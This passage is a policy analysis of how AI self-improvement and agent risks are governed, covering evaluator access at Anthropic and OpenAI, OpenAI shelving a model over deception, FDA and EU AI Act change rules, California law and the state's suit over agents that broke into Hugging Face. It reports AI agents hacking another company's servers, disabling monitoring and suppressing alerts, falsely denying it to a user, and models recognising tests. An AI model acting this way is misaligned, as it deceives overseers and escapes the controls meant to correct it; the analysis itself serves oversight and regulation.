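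On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more lasting arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The company compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

METR's staff have access similar to a bank examiner's, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish what it finds. Its staff therefore do not provide external correction as defined earlier, although a critical report could influence employees, investors or lawmakers who have some power over the company.

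Redactions weaken even that influence. Readers of METR's study of acceleration had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to a passage quoted by Brinsa. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details. Anthropic's case for the redactions would be easier to accept if someone outside the company decided what was too sensitive to publish.

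OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This partly addresses a complaint in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 described tests by outside organisations for biological risks, cyber risks and the hiding of abilities, but none for self-improvement. But evaluating a model's alignment is different from deciding whether the company has crossed its self-improvement threshold. METR now works with both companies, which should help it compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect both.

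### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a weakness in OpenAI's framework and later led to new rules. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

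In August, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

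Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company planned to extend the framework but kept applying the existing version in the meantime. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, giving Astra that rating, and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

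OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

The reported reason was the model's behaviour, not its capabilities, so the company tested for safety directly and gave up a release because of the result. OpenAI had earlier released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. Giving up this release had limited consequences, however, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

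The decision also left a flawed older version in use, as the keep rule did in the authorization experiment. That version was GPT-6 Astra, which was one of the two models behind the October incidents. Shelving a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where it could help build its successor.

### Five risks and the rules for them

Anthropic's policy does not address agents that lose a safeguard by modifying themselves. It requires a new analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, so an agent that became less safe without becoming more capable would not trigger one. The 2024 version came closer to covering this because it called for a full reassessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. OpenAI announced in August that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training".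 That could catch refusals that weaken during training, but the announcement does not mention changes an agent saves to its own memory or tools after release.

Anthropic's policy covers sabotage of successor systems better than faults passed to them by accident. Its threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems with "the opportunity to manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed". The policy does not mention traits that pass unnoticed through ordinary-looking data. Anthropic plans to search development logs for training data that conflict with Claude's constitution, its public statement of how Claude should behave. Such a search would miss the number sequences that made student models prefer owls.

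Anthropic makes a related assumption in the August report, where it cites its experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in current ones. That experience is reasonable evidence if each model's faults arise separately, but it is weaker if newer models learned from the output of older ones, because both may share an undetected fault.

Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other harms, including most manipulation of users, to the company's usage rules and research. Its recommendations for the industry include evidence that models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users", but as part of the case against catastrophic sabotage. A flattering update like GPT-4o's would not reach any of the policy's thresholds. In April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed persuasion from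 the risks its framework tracks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm.

All the frameworks depend on tests, and the results can be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic says it makes no guarantees partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It wants outside reviewers who understand how tests can mislead, and its August report lists undetected evaluation awareness as a limitation. But the policy sets no limit on how often a model can recognise tests before a good result should no longer count.

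Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added research categories for models that conceal their capabilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent shutdown. Unlike the tracked risks, these categories have no High or Critical thresholds. A threshold would be useful here. For example, a developer could disregard a safety test if the model behaved much worse on the items it did not recognise as a test.

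The frameworks have improved most in how they cover models used inside the company, which can do harm long before release. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But the 30 days start with that decision, so the model may already have been in use for some time. OpenAI's main rule for High models concerns deployment, and it adds safeguards during development only at Critical. The July agents, some of which ran on a model rated High, were still in testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes sandboxes for research, as well as alignment tests and close monitoring for models the company uses internally.

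### Measuring speed instead of safety

A company could have all the failures seen in the earlier experiments and remain far below every threshold for AI research. Absolute Zero's models refused less often, agent 114 removed its log markers and GPT-4o flattered users after an update, all without speeding up AI research.

Suppose two companies start with models that carry out 1% of harmful requests. The first doubles its pace of progress, and each new generation still carries out 1%. The second keeps its old pace, but the share of harmful requests its models carry out rises by half with each generation and reaches 7.6% after five. Only the first company crosses the acceleration threshold, although the second has the less safe model.

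The companies have a good reply to part of this objection. Speed matters because it leaves less time to find a fault before the next model inherits it. They also consider alignment. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems, and OpenAI was willing to shelve a model that failed its alignment tests. Anthropic also argues that nobody can yet specify which tests and safeguards future models will need. It found its earlier lists of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to require an argument that a system is safe.

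The reply is weaker for systems that change continually. A safety argument describes a system at one point in time, and Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. At OpenAI's example pace of four weeks per generation, six months would cover about six generations. An agent that edits its own memory or code could go through thousands of versions without counting as a new model. The requirement for extra analysis depends on the company noticing that risk or capability has risen significantly, which is difficult when safeguards are lost gradually.

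Rules could also be based on how a system is set up. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit developing ways to govern self-improving AI. The three dimensions that Gong and colleagues describe suggest how such a rule might work. A system that can rewrite its evaluator, keep the change in later versions and run without outside review would face the strictest checks, however slowly it improved. A faster system would face lighter checks if engineers reviewed every change and could reverse it.

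Such rules would have their own loopholes. A company could nominally keep a person in the loop by having one engineer approve hundreds of changes an hour. Configurations are also harder to compare between companies than a rate of progress, and an unusual design might not fit any category. The rules would therefore work better alongside the existing thresholds than in place of them.

Whichever systems it covered, a rule requiring companies to check whether each change preserved safety would need a fixed earlier version for comparison, tests the system could not alter, and a decision in advance about what to run if a new version failed. Testing every small change in full would take too many resources, but a company could run a short set of tests on each change and the full set whenever a change affected permissions, the evaluator or the improvement procedure. OpenAI already accepts a 20% overhead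 for monitoring its most capable models, so overhead alone is a poor reason not to try this.

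## Laws for systems that keep changing, and who answers for them

US law already requires something like these checks for medical devices. A maker that significantly changes a device's software normally has to apply for permission again, which would be impractical for software that keeps learning. Since 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has therefore had the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application.

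### Approving changes before they happen

A plan has three parts under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024. The maker first lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from another type of scanner. For each change, it then describes the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change compared with the original device, and of all the changes together.

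The maker cannot use the plan to release a change that fails its tests. It has to keep records, tell users that the device may change, and update the labelling when it does. The FDA can require a report if the device does not work as intended under the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

In 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan of this kind. The agency's 2019 discussion paper illustrates the limits of such plans with an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. Suppose the original catches 95 of 100 emergencies and gives 400 false alarms a month. Under the plan, the maker can release a version that still catches 95 and gives 300 false alarms, but not one that catches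 only 90, even if it gives just 100 false alarms. If a new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker needs new permission to sell it for that purpose, because the plan covered only detection.

The 2022 law also prevents a series of small declines from lowering the standard for new devices. Makers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any planned changes were made.

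These plans work best when the maker decides what will change. Nobody could have listed the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits in advance, because its agents generated them as it ran. A regulator could instead approve limits on the changes, like those engineers set for factory controllers. For example, the monitor might be allowed to adjust its alarm threshold within a fixed range but have no access to its own tests.

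The number of changes is a harder problem. If the tests wrongly pass 5% of harmful changes, a maker that proposes two harmful changes has a 10% chance of releasing at least one. A system that generates 80 has a 98% chance, since $1-0.95^{80}=0.98$. Rejecting a change leaves the old version running, as the keep rule did in the authorization experiment, so someone still has to check that the old version is safe.

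The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that a system makes by learning do not count if the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) planned and documented them at the first assessment. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time.

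The EU rule is looser than the FDA's. The provider has to describe the planned changes in detail, but for most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, it does the assessment itself. The provider can therefore write the plan, approve it, and later decide whether a change falls within it. Regulators can investigate afterwards, but they may not know that the system has changed.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, most high-risk systems already in use when the new requirements start will have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. This test is much harder to apply to a system that makes many small changes to itself, none of them significant alone, than to a redesigned product released by a company.

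### Feedback loops, stop buttons and manipulation

Article 15 comes closest to a rule on closed loops. It requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence what the system does later. A hiring system could create such a loop if it learned only from the careers of people it had selected. If it wrongly rejected most applicants from one school, it would collect almost no evidence that applicants from that school could do the job.

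The wording fits that case better than it fits the loss of safeguards in self-trained models such as Absolute Zero, which became less cautious but not obviously biased. The same article also requires high-risk systems to stay accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives, and this broader duty may help. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, partly to catch risks from continued learning.

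Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The overseers must be able to monitor the system, understand its limits, override its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of this bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce.

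A stop button also helps only if someone knows when to press it. In October, one of OpenAI's agents falsely told its user that it had not removed a program's monitoring. The article does not expressly forbid giving a system access to its own monitoring or stop button, but a regulator could reasonably argue that people cannot effectively oversee a system that can disable either one.

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the Act applies to all AI systems on the market, including chatbots. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices say the ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation, as when a system learns manipulative techniques because they get better human feedback.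 The guidelines also say the ban may cover a dangerous system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and behaves well until the evaluation ends.

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated therapy chatbots singled out users who would reward harmful encouragement. If a company sold such chatbots, there would be a strong case for applying the ban. The case against the GPT-4o update is less clear. Its flattery affected a huge number of people, but a regulator would have to show that it changed particular decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines also excuse incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions. But the guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes, so courts may read the ban differently.

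The 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It delayed the high-risk requirements but left the manipulation ban in force. The dates below come from the amendment and the European Commission's timeline for the Act.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | Since 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
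| New assessment after a substantial modification | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Feedback loops and human oversight, listed uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Feedback loops and human oversight, AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

The third date has little practical effect yet. The consolidated text at ai-act-law.eu shows that the delay does not cover the section containing Article 43, but the assessments under that article check compliance with requirements that do not apply until 2027 or 2028.

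Most of the systems in the earlier experiments would fall outside the high-risk rules even then, because coding agents and general chatbots are not on the list. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company can therefore run a self-modifying agent in its own laboratory without meeting these rules, though other laws still apply if the agent breaks into someone else's computers.

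### Rules for the most capable models

Separate EU rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these rules. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must still comply with the rules in some other way. The Commission says most relevant providers have signed.

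According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. Each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, within the Code's requirements.

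The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI without human direction, as possible sources of this risk, but does not ban either. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so it fits a propaganda system better than a chatbot that has drifted into flattery.

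Signatories must also report serious incidents to the authorities, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so they would not have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

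California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, by default every three months.

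The law therefore applies inside the laboratory, where the EU's rules for high-risk systems do not. But each company writes its own framework, and the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground.

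A model's deception of its developer can also count, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The October agent's false denial might meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties. The maximum penalty for breaking the EU's manipulation ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

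Both laws use training compute to decide which models to cover, but training compute is a poor measure of self-modification. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, made a small model far better at programming exercises by improving only its scaffold. This added no training compute, so it would not have brought the model closer to either threshold.

### Proposed bans and an international compact

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI.

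Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement and described it as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the process that could leave people too little time to correct mistakes. But a ban on "AI that builds better AI" might cover ordinary coding assistants, because Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code. If prosecutors instead had to prove in a controlled comparison that a new improvement procedure worked better than the old one, the ban would cover hardly any system until recursive self-improvement was well under way.

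A workable ban could forbid a specific arrangement, such as an AI changing its own training process or evaluator and adopting the result without approval from a person who can refuse. This would be easier to check than a ban based on a general definition of self-improvement. Inspectors would still need access to companies' systems and would have to tell real approval from a formality.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

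The compact could help with the race between companies, where each may be willing to wait only if it can see its rivals waiting too. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover nearly all leading developers. But for now the compact is a plan for negotiations, and principles alone would not settle who may inspect a data centre or what happens to a country that refuses.

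### The responsibility gap

Rules made in advance will not prevent every harm, and a learning system makes it less clear who should answer for what remains. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and control it.
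2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves its maker.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict or control everything it does.
4. So there are some harms for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself, because it does not understand blame or pay compensation in any ordinary sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

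The argument is strongest when the harm is a real surprise. Before researchers reported subliminal learning in 2025, a developer could hardly have known that sequences of numbers might pass on a harmful trait. The argument is much weaker for the customer-service agent that gave refunds to people who had asked only about company policy. Nobody could have predicted which customers would get refunds, but a company that rewards an agent for high ratings can expect it to be too generous. People are often responsible for a kind of harm even if they didn't foresee its details, as when someone's dog has bitten before and bites again.

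Another reply traces responsibility back to earlier choices. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that people have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and if someone involved in its design or use understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. On this view, a company cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody understood the system, because it chose to release a system that nobody understood. This answer is convincing when the company had a safer alternative, but less convincing when a developer took every known precaution and still missed the fault.

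The law can also impose strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. An injured person can then claim from the maker without having to prove who made which mistake. A new EU directive makes clear that such rules cover software, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

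Foresight still matters under the directive, because a maker can usually defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it. Money may not be enough, either. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people also want to find someone who deserves punishment, and that robots may leave a "retribution gap" when nobody does.

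The gap can also come from having too many contributors. A faulty medical agent might combine a model from one company, training data from another and ratings from thousands of patients. Each contributor could say its own part did little harm. Assigning duties in advance would help. For example, the company that runs the agent could be responsible for testing the whole system, and its suppliers for disclosing what they know.

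The replies leave a much smaller gap than Matthias described. The gap also shrinks as research reveals new kinds of failure, because developers can no longer call them unforeseeable. But if companies are liable only for what they know, they have an incentive to run fewer tests. Laws can counter this by holding them liable for what a careful company would have found out.

### California's suit against OpenAI

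A court may soon have to apply these ideas. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance", the legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the public. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

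Matthias's argument would suggest the defence that nobody could have known what the agents would do. Bonta's case depends on rejecting that defence. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the specific event. OpenAI could hardly have predicted in May that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a scorer, but the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI's staff had noticed unauthorised activity in late May and again in June. The state therefore has a stronger case against the decision to resume testing in July than against the original decision to run the test.

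Those warnings matter under a common US test for carelessness, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose monitoring a test costs $200,000 and a break-in would cost $5 million. If the chance of a break-in is 1%, the expected loss is $50,000 and the monitoring seems too expensive. If a warning raises the chance to 10%, the expected loss is $500,000 and running the test without monitoring becomes careless. Public nuisance has different rules, but what a company knew can matter there too. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous.

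The state also cites OpenAI's report in October that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and the company's later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both came after the attack, so they cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July. They are better evidence for the order Bonta wants, because they suggest that the danger has not passed. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions "80 known incidents", but only those that OpenAI knew about before the attack could have warned it.

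OpenAI says that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The complaint about being singled out is fair if the state ignores similar conduct elsewhere, but it is a poor argument that the problem was unforeseeable, because a careful lab should prepare for a problem that every major lab knows about.

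OpenAI cannot simply blame the agents either. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. The law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so a court may have to decide how it applies when the state sues on the public's behalf.

OpenAI may do better by arguing that the attack was not a public nuisance. Its agents broke into one company's servers, and that company could bring its own claim. Bonta replies that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The judge would then have to decide how large a risk must be to count as an interference with the public's rights, even if most of the feared harm has not happened.

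If the state wins, the court could order OpenAI to stop or change a dangerous practice, which an evaluator such as METR cannot do. But the state filed its case four months after the break-in, and a trial could take years.
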